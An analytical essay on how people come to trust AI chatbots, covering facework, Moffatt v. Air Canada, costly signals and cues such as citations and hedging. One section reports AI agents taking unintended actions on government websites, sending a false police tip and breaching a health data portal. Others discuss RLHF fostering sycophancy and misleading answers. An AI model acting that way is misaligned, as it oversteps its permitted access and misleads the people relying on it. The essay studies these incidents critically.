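Much of this advice is sensible, but it aims to promote trust, and some of it would work whether or not the trust was warranted. Experts do disagree about what fairness requires, and a representative who avoids the subject is keeping a real problem backstage. Knowles and Richards would presumably answer that the institution should first agree on a definition, but until it has, an honest representative would say that it hasn't. They also wanted representatives to explain that AI is intelligent only in the specific contexts for which developers have optimised it. This was reasonable in 2021 but would now mislead people about a chatbot that writes software and also answers questions about anticoagulants.

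They also count companies that build or use AI among its most visible representatives, but exclude them from "AI-as-an-institution". Kroeger's work suggests that this distinction matters because people can single out an organisation, compare it with others and test it over repeated dealings, whereas they tend to take a wider system for granted. A company that handles a complaint well may therefore earn trust for itself without greatly increasing trust in AI generally.

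### Whether explaining a model damages trust

Explanation is the most surprising item on the list. Knowles and Richards object to it because it seems to give the public the job of judging a model. Similarly, a customer who asked a pharmacist about ibuprofen and received a research paper on clotting might start to question the pharmacist's role. They add that a description of the mechanism leaves out what matters most for accountability, such as who decided that the model was good enough and why. But they would keep a model out of decisions altogether if nobody could explain its output to the relevant experts.

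The claim follows from their theory, and they did not test it on anyone. It also conflicts with Strange's view in *Beyond 'Our product is trusted!'*, which describes trust in medical AI as a negotiation between patients, clinicians, developers and the rest of society, rather than an end state that regulation can secure. He argues that this negotiation has to stay open as the technology and people's needs change. He draws on Jacques Derrida's account of democracy as always "to come", in which a country that declared the work finished would close off the argument that makes it democratic. Strange also asks whether developers trust users. He says, from anecdote, that many see public involvement in design as a hindrance to innovation. If he is right, a rule that the public need not understand AI would suit those developers and widen an already large gap in knowledge. He offers no evidence that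 negotiation makes trust better founded, and acknowledges that he has no easy answers about how to organise it.

Distinguishing between kinds of explanation resolves part of the disagreement. An account of how a neural network turns text into numbers would be of little use to the woman with the sore back. It would help her more to know that a model can give a fluent answer that is wrong, and that nobody checks individual answers before she reads them. Telling her this fits Knowles and Richards' own request that representatives be clear about what AI can and cannot do. The reasons for a particular decision are a third kind of explanation. Knowles and Richards expect lawsuits to build up the norms for AI, but a job applicant who never learns why a model rejected her is unlikely to sue.

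So the claim is plausible for inner workings, but weak for limitations and for reasons that affect someone's rights. Even where an explanation reduces trust, the reduction may be justified. If people trust a model less after learning how its provider tested it, the testing may have been poor.

### Spokesman, professional or chatbot

An AI company's spokesperson is the most obvious human representative of its model, but is not an access point for most users, because they never deal with that person. Some users have watched an interview with the company's head or read its announcements, but Giddens treats news from the media as a separate influence on trust, alongside experience at access points.

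The professional who uses the tool is a better candidate for an access point. When a doctor consults a model about a scan, the patient meets the doctor. Strange discusses a common arrangement in which the model proposes a diagnosis and the clinician formally makes it. The patient trusts her doctor, who seems to be vouching for the model. Doctors cannot explain in detail how the model or most drugs work, but others in their profession can explain the drugs. Strange doubts that even specialists can explain the model. Overworked clinicians may also accept or reject a model's output without properly reviewing it, and may gradually lose the skill to know when to step in. Strange borrows Reuben Binns's phrase "human-in-the-loophole" for a supervisor whose presence makes the risk look smaller than it is. In such cases, the doctor's presence still reassures the patient, even though the doctor has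 not checked the model's output.

Even without AI, it is uncertain whether trust in a professional spreads to the system behind her. *Trust in health care encounters and systems*, a case study of British pensioners living in Spain, found that they knew little about health systems in the abstract and that their confidence came from visits to particular institutions. The paper also cites a contrasting study by Calnan and Rowe, in which patients with diabetes had good experiences with a clinician but did not think better of the health service as a whole. Their opinion of the service followed press stories about mismanagement and poor hygiene. The pensioner study concludes that good encounters may be necessary but not sufficient for trust in a system. If the same applies to AI, a patient could be content with how her doctor uses a model and still distrust the technology.

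Someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen meets neither a doctor nor a spokesman, so she arguably has no access point. Giddens allows that people can trust some abstract systems without meeting anyone responsible for them, as they do when they accept a banknote. Unlike a banknote, though, a chatbot replies to questions in a sympathetic tone, so it may serve partly as a representative.

### Can a chatbot do facework?

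*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that users assume a chatbot is right because it seems knowledgeable, attribute human intentions to it, and infer from one good quality, such as fluency, that it has others. As a result, they often trust it sooner and more than people trust industrial machinery, and their trust depends less on how well it performs. Many users are also polite to chatbots. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said users' pleases and thank-yous cost his company tens of millions a year and called it "money well spent". According to *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), an earlier study by Lumer and colleagues found that speakers use face-saving tactics even with robots, which have no self-image to protect.

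Chatbots' replies take the form of facework, at least towards the user. *ELEPHANT* (2025) uses Goffman's concept to define social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's face too much, either by sympathising and agreeing or by being indirect and avoiding conflict. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) describes how a person who refuses a request with apologies and explanations spares the other person's face but loses some of her own, whereas a critical refusal makes the other person lose face. A chatbot can apologise in the same words, but it is hard to see what it loses by doing so.

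A chatbot's manner can count as facework even though a company trained it. Airlines also train their cabin crew, whose cheerfulness Giddens describes as stereotyped. On Kroeger's account, training should even help trust spread from the chatbot to its provider, because outsiders attribute to an organisation whatever they take to be typical of it. A provider's chatbot has much the same manner with every user, so almost everything about that manner is typical of the provider.

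The case against applying facework to chatbots starts with Goffman's remark that a person's face is on loan from society and can be withdrawn. A pharmacist who confidently gives bad advice may feel ashamed, lose her customers' respect and perhaps lose her licence, so she has reasons not to claim more than she knows. A chatbot has no such standing to lose. *How To Do Things With Prompts* similarly argues that users' rudeness can't threaten a chatbot's face, because it has none. Goffman also noticed that people who expect never to deal with each other again are free to make grand claims about themselves that the future will discredit, which describes a chatbot's situation better than a pharmacist's.

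Kroeger's definition requires agency, and in 2012 he wrote that organisational actors, by which he meant employees, "are not pre-programmed robots". Today's chatbots do not follow a fixed script either, so improvisation alone does not separate them from human representatives. A more important difference is that dealing with a chatbot does not remind users of fallible people. A customer can see that a trainee pharmacist is nervous and ask for a colleague. A chatbot gives no such sign when a question is beyond it, and the user cannot tell whether the representative or the underlying expertise is at fault, because she meets both as one thing.

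Users seem to place chatbots somewhere in between. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reviews research in which people expected AI to behave fairly and cooperatively but felt less obliged to reciprocate. The mutual protection of face that Goffman described becomes lopsided with a chatbot, because only the user has face to protect.

The most defensible answer is that the provider does facework through the chatbot. The provider chooses the chatbot's manner, and its own standing suffers if that manner proves hollow. The chatbot itself does not do facework in Goffman's sense, though it can at least appear to in Kroeger's, since his definition depends partly on what observers see. The user may then feel reassured as though by a representative, although nobody in the conversation would suffer for being wrong. Whether that reassurance has any basis depends on whether the provider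 has to answer for the chatbot's mistakes.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in the Canadian small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page with the correct policy, which excluded applications after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the two discussed applying after travel. Moffatt paid about $1,630 for the flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused a refund.

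Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that it made no difference whether the mistake came from the chatbot or a static page. He found Moffatt's reliance reasonable, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

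Air Canada had grouped the chatbot with its representatives, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for what customers read there. Rivers therefore did not need to decide whether a chatbot can represent anyone. The case also shows that overreliance can be reasonable. Moffatt overrelied on the chatbot, in the sense of following a wrong answer, but this was reasonable because the airline's name was at the top of the page, and the chatbot's own qualities mattered little.

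A human employee had to deal with the chatbot's error. In February 2023 a representative admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. This was facework of a sort, but the airline offered a $200 coupon instead of the refund.

Lawyers have warned against reading too much into the decision. In a message to an academic mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, mainly criticizes the decision for giving so little detail about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada had not explained what kind of chatbot it used, and might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. It also did not appear to rely on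 website terms that disclaimed liability, which are common for AI systems.

The older cases that McCarthy Tétrault cites treat a computer as its owner's tool, because any intention behind its output comes from the people who programmed and used it. That reasoning is harder to apply to a model whose developers do not write its replies. Future courts will also have to divide responsibility between the firm that built a model and the firm that put it on a website. The woman taking warfarin would have a weaker case than Moffatt, because an airline can reasonably be expected to know its own fares, while the provider of a general chatbot may have promised nothing about medicine and probably displays a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes.

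### Companies that report their own failures

AI companies sometimes publish accounts of their own models' misbehaviour. These reports are facework by people on behalf of a company, and they reveal part of the backstage that experts usually hide. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the company's chatbot, Claude, acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic already published a document about each new model and wanted to issue separate reports like this one more often. It said it published the report for transparency, called the real-world impact minimal, and judged the behaviour much less severe than incidents it had reported earlier in the year. It had notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended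 actions on US government websites* (2026), by the news agency IANS, adds that the company had restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

This facework may have been sincere. Goffman pointed out that people protect their face for many motives, and that their conduct doesn't reveal which. By the standards of Knowles and Richards, openly acknowledging harmful behaviour is positive facework because it suggests that someone is in control and shows what counts as unacceptable. IANS reported that the incidents prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems, which brought in an authority from outside the company. But Anthropic judged the severity itself. It also withheld the names of the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names readers cannot check most of the account.

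One affected party, the Philadelphia police, did speak publicly after a Claude model sent them a false tip about an unsolved killing. Wilson (2026), in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, dates the tip to 18 July. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) says the company notified the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later and two days before the report came out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the delay, which the press put at two months, "unacceptable". Officials then met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), so people had to repair the relationship, as with Air Canada.

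OpenAI had a similar problem in Australia. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that one of the company's agents breached a data portal of the public health insurer in June, and that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Late disclosure especially damages this kind of facework. A prompt report is some evidence that a company watches its models and tells the people they affect. When the report comes months later, those people may reasonably suspect that the company noticed late, or that it noticed and kept quiet.

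Companies also cannot control how others retell their reports. Anthropic's title refers to "unintended model actions", but the technology site Engadget covered the same report under the much blunter headline *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026). Many more people probably saw such headlines than read the original.

How such reports affect users' trust is an open question, since an official's anger and a harsh headline don't measure it. Giddens thought that experts conceal mistakes because lay people feel safer not knowing about them, which implies that disclosure lowers trust, while Knowles and Richards expect public acknowledgement to raise it. Calnan and Rowe's findings on diabetes patients suggest a third possibility, that bad news changes what people think of AI in general but barely changes their view of the chatbot they use every day. To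 find out, researchers would need to compare people who read a company's own report with people who learned of the same incident from the press and people who heard nothing about it.

They would also need to ask what the trust was about. A report that an agent misused a website during testing is weak evidence of whether the same company's chatbot gives good advice on ibuprofen. It is better evidence of whether the company looks for failures and admits them, but even that is hard to judge by comparing companies, because a provider that publishes nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked.

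## When a cue carries information about reliability

A user might trust a chatbot more because its company reports frankly on its own failures, because the layout is tidy, or because a badge appears beside the company's name. Only some cues appear more often with good answers than with bad ones. A user who cannot check the answers can identify these cues by asking how often each one accompanies right and wrong answers, and how hard it would be for a poor provider to display it.

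### From a model's qualities to a user's judgement

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, present MATCH, an account of how a model's qualities are communicated to users. In their account, trust should depend on the model's ability, the benevolence of the intentions behind it and the integrity of its process. These are close to the three features that Lee and See looked for in machines. Users cannot see these qualities directly, so the system has to provide signs of them. Liao and Sundar call the parts of a system that do this affordances, and name three. AI-generated content is the output itself, such as a suggested diagnosis. Transparency includes explanations, test results and documentation. Interaction includes the look of the screen, the settings a user can change and the ratings other people have left.

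In the last step, users turn these cues into a judgement. They may think carefully about what a cue shows, which Liao and Sundar call systematic processing, or they may apply a rule of thumb, which they call heuristic processing. People tend to fall back on rules of thumb when they lack the motivation or the ability to think the matter through. Three of these rules come up often with AI:

- The machine heuristic is the belief that machines are more reliable than people. Someone who accepts a chatbot's figure for her tax bill over her accountant's, because computers don't get sums wrong, is using it.
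- The authority heuristic means following whoever counts as an authority on the subject. A patient uses it when she trusts a symptom checker because the screen shows a regulator's certificate.
- The bandwagon heuristic means following the crowd, as when a student picks the chatbot at the top of the download chart.

According to MATCH, Liao and Sundar's synthesis of earlier research, trust can go wrong because a cue doesn't reflect the model's quality or because a user misreads a cue that does. Liao and Sundar illustrate this with an imaginary symptom checker that lists the symptoms behind its diagnosis. Jessie, a doctor, can spot a flaw in the list, but Eric, a patient, may assume the app is competent because it explains itself. Liao and Sundar did not test MATCH on users, and they say researchers still need to find out which cues people notice.

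### How much a cue should change a user's mind

A diagnostic cue is one that appears more often with reliable output than with unreliable output. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an answer is right once the user has seen the cue:

P(right | cue) = P(cue | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(cue | right) × P(right) + P(cue | wrong) × P(wrong)]

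Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 700 of them right, and 90% of the right answers include a cue, such as a neat summary at the end. The cue's value as a sign of reliability depends on how many of the 300 wrong answers also include it.

| Share of wrong answers with the cue | Right answers with the cue | Wrong answers with the cue | Chance of being right, with the cue | Chance of being right, without it |
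|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 630 | 240 | about 72% | about 54% |
| 30% | 630 | 90 | 87.5% | 25% |

If 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones have the summary, seeing it should raise the user's confidence that an answer is right only slightly, from 70% to about 72%. If only 30% of wrong answers have it, her confidence should rise to 87.5%. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 1.125 in the first case and 3 in the second. At a ratio of 1, she learns nothing from the summary. This is easy to get wrong in everyday use, because a person may remember that good answers nearly always had the summary without noticing how often wrong answers had it too.

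The chance that an answer is right also depends on how accurate the chatbot is on the subject. On an obscure subject where only 30% of its answers are right, the better of these two cues raises the chance to just 56%, so even a diagnostic cue can leave the user with an answer that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

Users rarely know these figures, because they would have to discover which answers were wrong before they could count how many of those carried a cue. Liao and Sundar recommend that researchers use a test from Jacovi and colleagues, which is to change the quality of the model behind the cue and see whether people's trust changes with it. If people trust a good model and a bad one equally, either the cue is uninformative or they are misreading it.

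### What it costs to fake a cue

Providers choose most of the cues that users see. A provider with a poor model has an incentive to copy the cues of a provider with a good one, unless copying them costs too much.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when such copying fails. In its example, an employer can see an applicant's education but not how productive she will be. Some workers produce output worth 1 and others produce output worth 2. Education does not make them more productive, but each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 in money and effort, and the more productive workers half that. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers can raise their pay by 1 by spending 0.75, so they get the education. The others would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so they don't. The employer's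 belief that educated workers are more productive therefore turns out to be correct.

The same reasoning applies to a seal of approval on a chatbot. Suppose the seal brings a firm extra business worth 10, and costs a reliable firm 4 to obtain and an unreliable firm 14. The reliable firm gains 6 by obtaining it, while the unreliable firm would lose 4 and so doesn't. A user who sees the seal can infer that the firm is reliable. If the seal costs both firms 4, both obtain it, and she can infer nothing from it.

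To be informative, a seal must cost unreliable firms more than reliable ones, but that difference is not enough. If the unreliable firm paid 8 instead of 14, it would still buy a seal worth 10. The seal's value can also change. If users come to trust it so much that it is worth 15, the unreliable firm can profitably pay 14 for it. A seal may therefore stop being informative because users trust it, unless whoever awards it makes it harder for unreliable firms to get.

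The price of a seal matters less than whether unreliable providers have to pay more for it. An application fee is the same for everyone, so it doesn't help users tell reliable providers from unreliable ones. An audit that tests the model's answers costs more for an unreliable provider, because the provider has to improve its model before it can pass. A promise to compensate users for harmful mistakes also costs more for a provider whose model makes more of them.

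Drawing on a related theory from evolutionary biology, Liao and Sundar urge the industry to favour "expensive" cues, such as thorough documentation, outside certification and customisable settings. But they define expense as any investment a creator must make to display the cue convincingly, which is too broad by Spence's test. A small company with a good model may be unable to afford the excellent documentation that a large company can buy for a poor one. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that costly cues could squeeze out smaller businesses. Where that happens, the cues are evidence of a firm's size more than its reliability.

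Spence's model needs adjusting for AI companies. He had in mind people who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals, and he warned that markets for consumer durables, among others, work differently. AI providers deal with the same users every day, so a provider may keep even an easily produced cue accurate to preserve its reputation. But this incentive protects users only against faults they are likely to discover.

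### A badge, a layout and a benchmark score

Suppose a chatbot has a badge confirming that a named company runs it. The badge appears on every answer, right or wrong, so it cannot help a user decide whether to believe a particular one. It can protect users from impostors, because the real company can easily prove its identity and a fraudster cannot, but it does not distinguish reliable companies from unreliable ones. Spence made the same point about education, which may be informative for some kinds of job but not others. Users may misread "verified" as a judgment of the answers. A badge from someone who had tested the model would be better evidence, though it would still describe the model's general record and not a particular reply.

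A polished layout is weak evidence of reliability because headings and bullet points are easy for a model to produce, and no harder when the content is false. Yet people do rely on appearance. Liao and Sundar cite a survey of about 2,500 people in which respondents mentioned a website's look more often than any other feature when judging whether to trust it. Liao and Sundar class this cue as prominent but irrelevant. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became worse at recognising chatbots' errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible. That finding concerns wording more than layout, and *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) notes that comparatively little research has examined features such as paragraphs versus bullet points. Layout could help users judge a particular model's reliability if its formatting tended to break down when its answers were unreliable, but users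 would have to know this about the model.

Benchmark scores, which are results on a standard set of test questions, are harder to classify. A score applies to the whole model, so it cannot distinguish one answer from another, but it can change the starting point in Bayes' rule. If a model answers 85% of realistic questions about drugs correctly, its user should start from about 85% rather than 70%, provided the test resembles the user's own questions. Liao and Sundar therefore distinguish a model's performance from the metric that stands for it, and treat only the metric as a cue.

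A developer can display a performance score just by copying the number from its own testing, so how well the score indicates reliability depends more on how hard it is to earn. If an outside body keeps the questions secret and runs the test itself, the developer of a weak model can raise the score only by improving the model. If the questions are public, the developer can train the model on them. Some well-known rankings also depend on which of two answers users prefer, so a developer can raise a model's rank by making it more likeable.

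### Are mental shortcuts irrational?

*Plausibility as Failure* attributes much misplaced trust to people treating tone, fluency and length as signs of expertise, especially when they are short of time. A person who takes ibuprofen because the advice was well laid out has reasoned badly, but this does not necessarily mean that people should stop using rules of thumb and examine each answer on its merits.

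But she may have no better method, since careful thought requires knowledge as well as effort. If she studied the chatbot's explanation of blood clotting for an hour, she might end up more confident but no more likely to be right. Liao and Sundar reply to the objection by distinguishing founded heuristics, which usually hold in the circumstances, from unfounded ones. They think it unrealistic to expect everyone to reason carefully all the time. By Bayes' rule, a person who follows a strongly diagnostic cue makes a sound inference with little effort. The reply is strongest where a cue is hard to fake, because such a cue will probably stay diagnostic.

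In hiring, a tailored application has served as a useful cue to an applicant's reliability. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off tasks. Before AI writing tools became common, employers favoured applicants whose proposals responded closely to the job description. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less, where the bids studied ranged from $30 to $250. This preference was justified because tailoring took effort, and applicants who made that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully.

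Those employers could learn from experience, though, because they found out whether the website they had paid for worked. Someone who asks a chatbot about drug interactions often never finds out whether the answer was right, and may also be unable to tell a well-founded heuristic from an unfounded one. Liao and Sundar themselves consider the authority heuristic well founded when Eric sees a certificate from the app maker's internal review board. Knowles and Richards would object that a company cannot vouch for itself. Spence's test supports their objection, because a company that controls the board can easily obtain the certificate however bad its model is. So shortcuts are reasonable when someone has made the cue hard to fake, but users need some way to know whether this has been done.

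### How cues lose their value

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some of its paying members a button that wrote a tailored application for them. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications around that date. Workers who had previously written less tailored letters gained the most from the tool, which narrowed the differences between applicants. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters workers had tailored themselves.

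Employers adapted by paying more attention to workers' reputation scores, which depend on past jobs and are harder to fake. The correlation between these scores and replies rose by 22%. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market without written applications to estimate what is lost when they carry no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers got hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in the share of jobs completed in the months after the button appeared, though they regard that result as preliminary. The two findings are compatible because letters in the real market still carried some information and employers could also use reputation scores.

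AI models may have made good writing weaker evidence of knowledge. Writing a clear, well-organised explanation of a drug interaction used to require knowing a fair amount about drugs, so the quality of the explanation was some evidence that the writer understood the subject, but a chatbot can write one just as easily when it is wrong.

Training can weaken a cue further. Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers with a certain cue, the chatbot tends to produce that cue more often, whether or not the answer is right.

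Selecting answers by a cue can make the cue much less informative. In the earlier example, the cue accompanied 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose the chatbot knows the answer to 70% of questions and always gets the others wrong. If it drafts four answers to each question and shows one with the cue whenever it can, nearly all the right answers will have the cue, but so will 76% of the wrong ones, because a wrong answer lacks the cue only if all four drafts do. The chance that an answer with the cue is right falls from 87.5% to about 75%. The model is as accurate as before and nobody has tried to deceive users, but those who trust the cue as much as they used to will now trust it too much.

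Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general condition for when training on a reward makes a trait more common. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with that multiplier among the answers the model would have given before training. They applied this to sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They took many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they then selected the highest-scoring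 of several answers, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the rest. Whether optimising for approval corrupts a cue therefore depends on whether the reward favours the truth in the case at hand.

Evidence that such training makes false answers more convincing to people is weaker than it first appeared. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answers about a long passage. After training on a general reward model, the answers were hardly more accurate, but evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong ones, up from 46.7%. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the reward model was never given the passage, and that the model being trained usually received too little of it to work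 out the answer. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so they have not shown that people would judge the new model's answers well.

This fits the example of the four drafts. A model that sometimes finds the right answer can learn to give it more often, but a model that cannot find it can improve only how its answers look. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They also stress that feedback from annotators, recruited by developers to rate answers, differs from feedback from ordinary users. Annotators can have instructions and time to check, while a user who presses a thumbs-up button may have only the cues to judge by.

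OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which users' approval misled the company. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Users' approval had been a useful cue for the company too, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it was a poor check on a model just trained to win approval. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over concerns about a model's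 behaviour even when tests with users look good.

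## Citations, expressed confidence and conversational manner

A user who presses a thumbs-up button is mostly reacting to the answer she just read. Besides its content, that answer may include links to sources, words such as "definitely" or "perhaps", several paragraphs of reasoning, and praise for her question. Researchers have tested all of these cues. Some asked people how much they trusted an answer, while others recorded whether people accepted wrong answers, and a cue can change one of these measures without changing the other.

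### Citations

If the chatbot's answer about warfarin links to a hospital leaflet, the woman with the sore back can open it and check the answer. A good link is also harder to fake than a neat layout, because anyone who opens it can see whether the leaflet supports the answer. Both advantages depend on people opening links, and a model can just as easily attach a link to a wrong answer.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how links affect trust, using an experiment with 4,927 people who broadly matched the US adult population. They preregistered the experiment, committing to their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each participant read nine answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines, and rated each one for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The measure of trust was the average of these ratings,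 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Li and Aral showed one group of 785 people AI answers with links, and another group of 814 the same answers without them. Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. The effect on trust was larger among people without a college degree. For seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral also made a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in these versions was only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

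These effects are small, and because Li and Aral put at most one bad link in each answer, they did not test whether people would trust an answer whose sources were all false. But participants do seem to have been poor at noticing bad links. They spent about six seconds longer on each page when it had links, and they clicked most on the first page, but people whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer no less than others did.

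Google's answer about government policies to fight inflation was wrong before the researchers made any changes. It included spending increases and tax cuts, which governments use against deflation, and it linked to an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links raised trust in this answer too, although users could have spotted the mistake from the article's title.

Li and Aral also added a sentence under some answers giving the percentage of users who had found such information helpful. They picked the percentage at random, so it carried no information. People trusted an answer 0.21 points less when the figure was between 5 and 35 percent than when it was between 65 and 95 percent, a larger difference than real links made.

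Information about sources can work much better when it reflects the quality of the answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and then writes an answer from them. For each of 30 questions, they prepared a better answer based on passages that covered the question well and a weaker one based either on passages about a single aspect of it or on the model's training alone.

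Twenty-one crowd workers chose which answer in each pair they trusted more, then chose again after seeing additional information about both. Depending on the question, this was a list of supporting passages, a link for each statement, or a note about what the answer left out. The information was always true, so an answer without sources carried a notice that nobody could trace its origin. Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons at first and in 165 afterwards. Links for each statement moved 27 judgements from the weaker answer to the better one, lists of passages moved 23, and notes about omissions moved 19.

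In their comments, workers often gave sources as a reason to trust an answer to a factual question, but largely dismissed them on matters of opinion. "Sources are not needed for subjective questions," one wrote. This seems sensible, since a citation cannot settle which Marvel film is best. But Łajewska and Balog deliberately chose factual questions for the two conditions with sources, so they did not compare the two types of question directly. Six of the workers also supplied 60% of the judgements. And since everyone had just read a notice criticising one of the answers, some may simply have followed it when choosing.

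The two experiments differ mainly in whether links indicated answer quality. Łajewska and Balog gave sources only to the better answers, while in Li and Aral's experiment both good and bad answers had links. Commercial chatbots are probably closer to Li and Aral's experiment, since earlier audits found that generated answers often contain unsupported claims or incorrect citations.

Neither experiment measured whether people acted on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), did measure this, and found that sources made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers to general-knowledge questions. This is compatible with Li and Aral's result, since a link may make an answer look more trustworthy to people who don't open it and still help those who do to catch a mistake.

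Reported trust can also fall without a detectable change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for asking questions about research papers that shows the claims in an answer beside the evidence for them. Its 26 test users trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations less than when they used an ordinary interface, usually considered a small to medium effect. Their reliance on its answers did not change significantly, though an experiment this small could easily miss a modest change. One explanation the paper offers is that people trusted the new interface more even as they trusted the model less.

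### Expressed confidence and answer length

A model's internal probabilities, such as those it assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question, often indicate how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers can compare these probabilities with the correct answers, but users do not normally see them. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared this internal confidence with the confidence of people who had read the model's explanations. The readers overestimated how accurate the answers were and were worse than the model's own probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence.

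Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found that longer answers did contain fewer errors, but error rates were only about a third of a percentage point lower for every extra 100 characters. An extra paragraph is therefore very weak evidence of accuracy and does not justify a noticeable increase in confidence.

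If a model's wording reflected its chances of being right, users could use it to judge how far to trust each sentence. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024) was an early test of whether people would use such a cue. In the experiment, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often, and got more of their own answers right. This seems to have been because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

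Hedging can reduce overreliance as well as trust, but in practice only if models hedge more when they are wrong. There is some reason to doubt that they do. Xiong and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, asked models to state their confidence and found that they were often overconfident, particularly on questions that need specialist knowledge. A model that hedged every medical answer would not help either, because the hedge would be like a fixed warning under the chat box, the same for right and wrong answers.

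Li and Aral expressed confidence through colour instead of words, highlighting statements in green if a valid source supported them and in orange if they had found conflicting evidence online. Answers with highlighting scored 0.16 points lower on trust than plain ones. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. Li and Aral conclude that showing a model's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low. However, no participant saw an answer with only green highlighting, so the experiment did not test the effect of high confidence alone.

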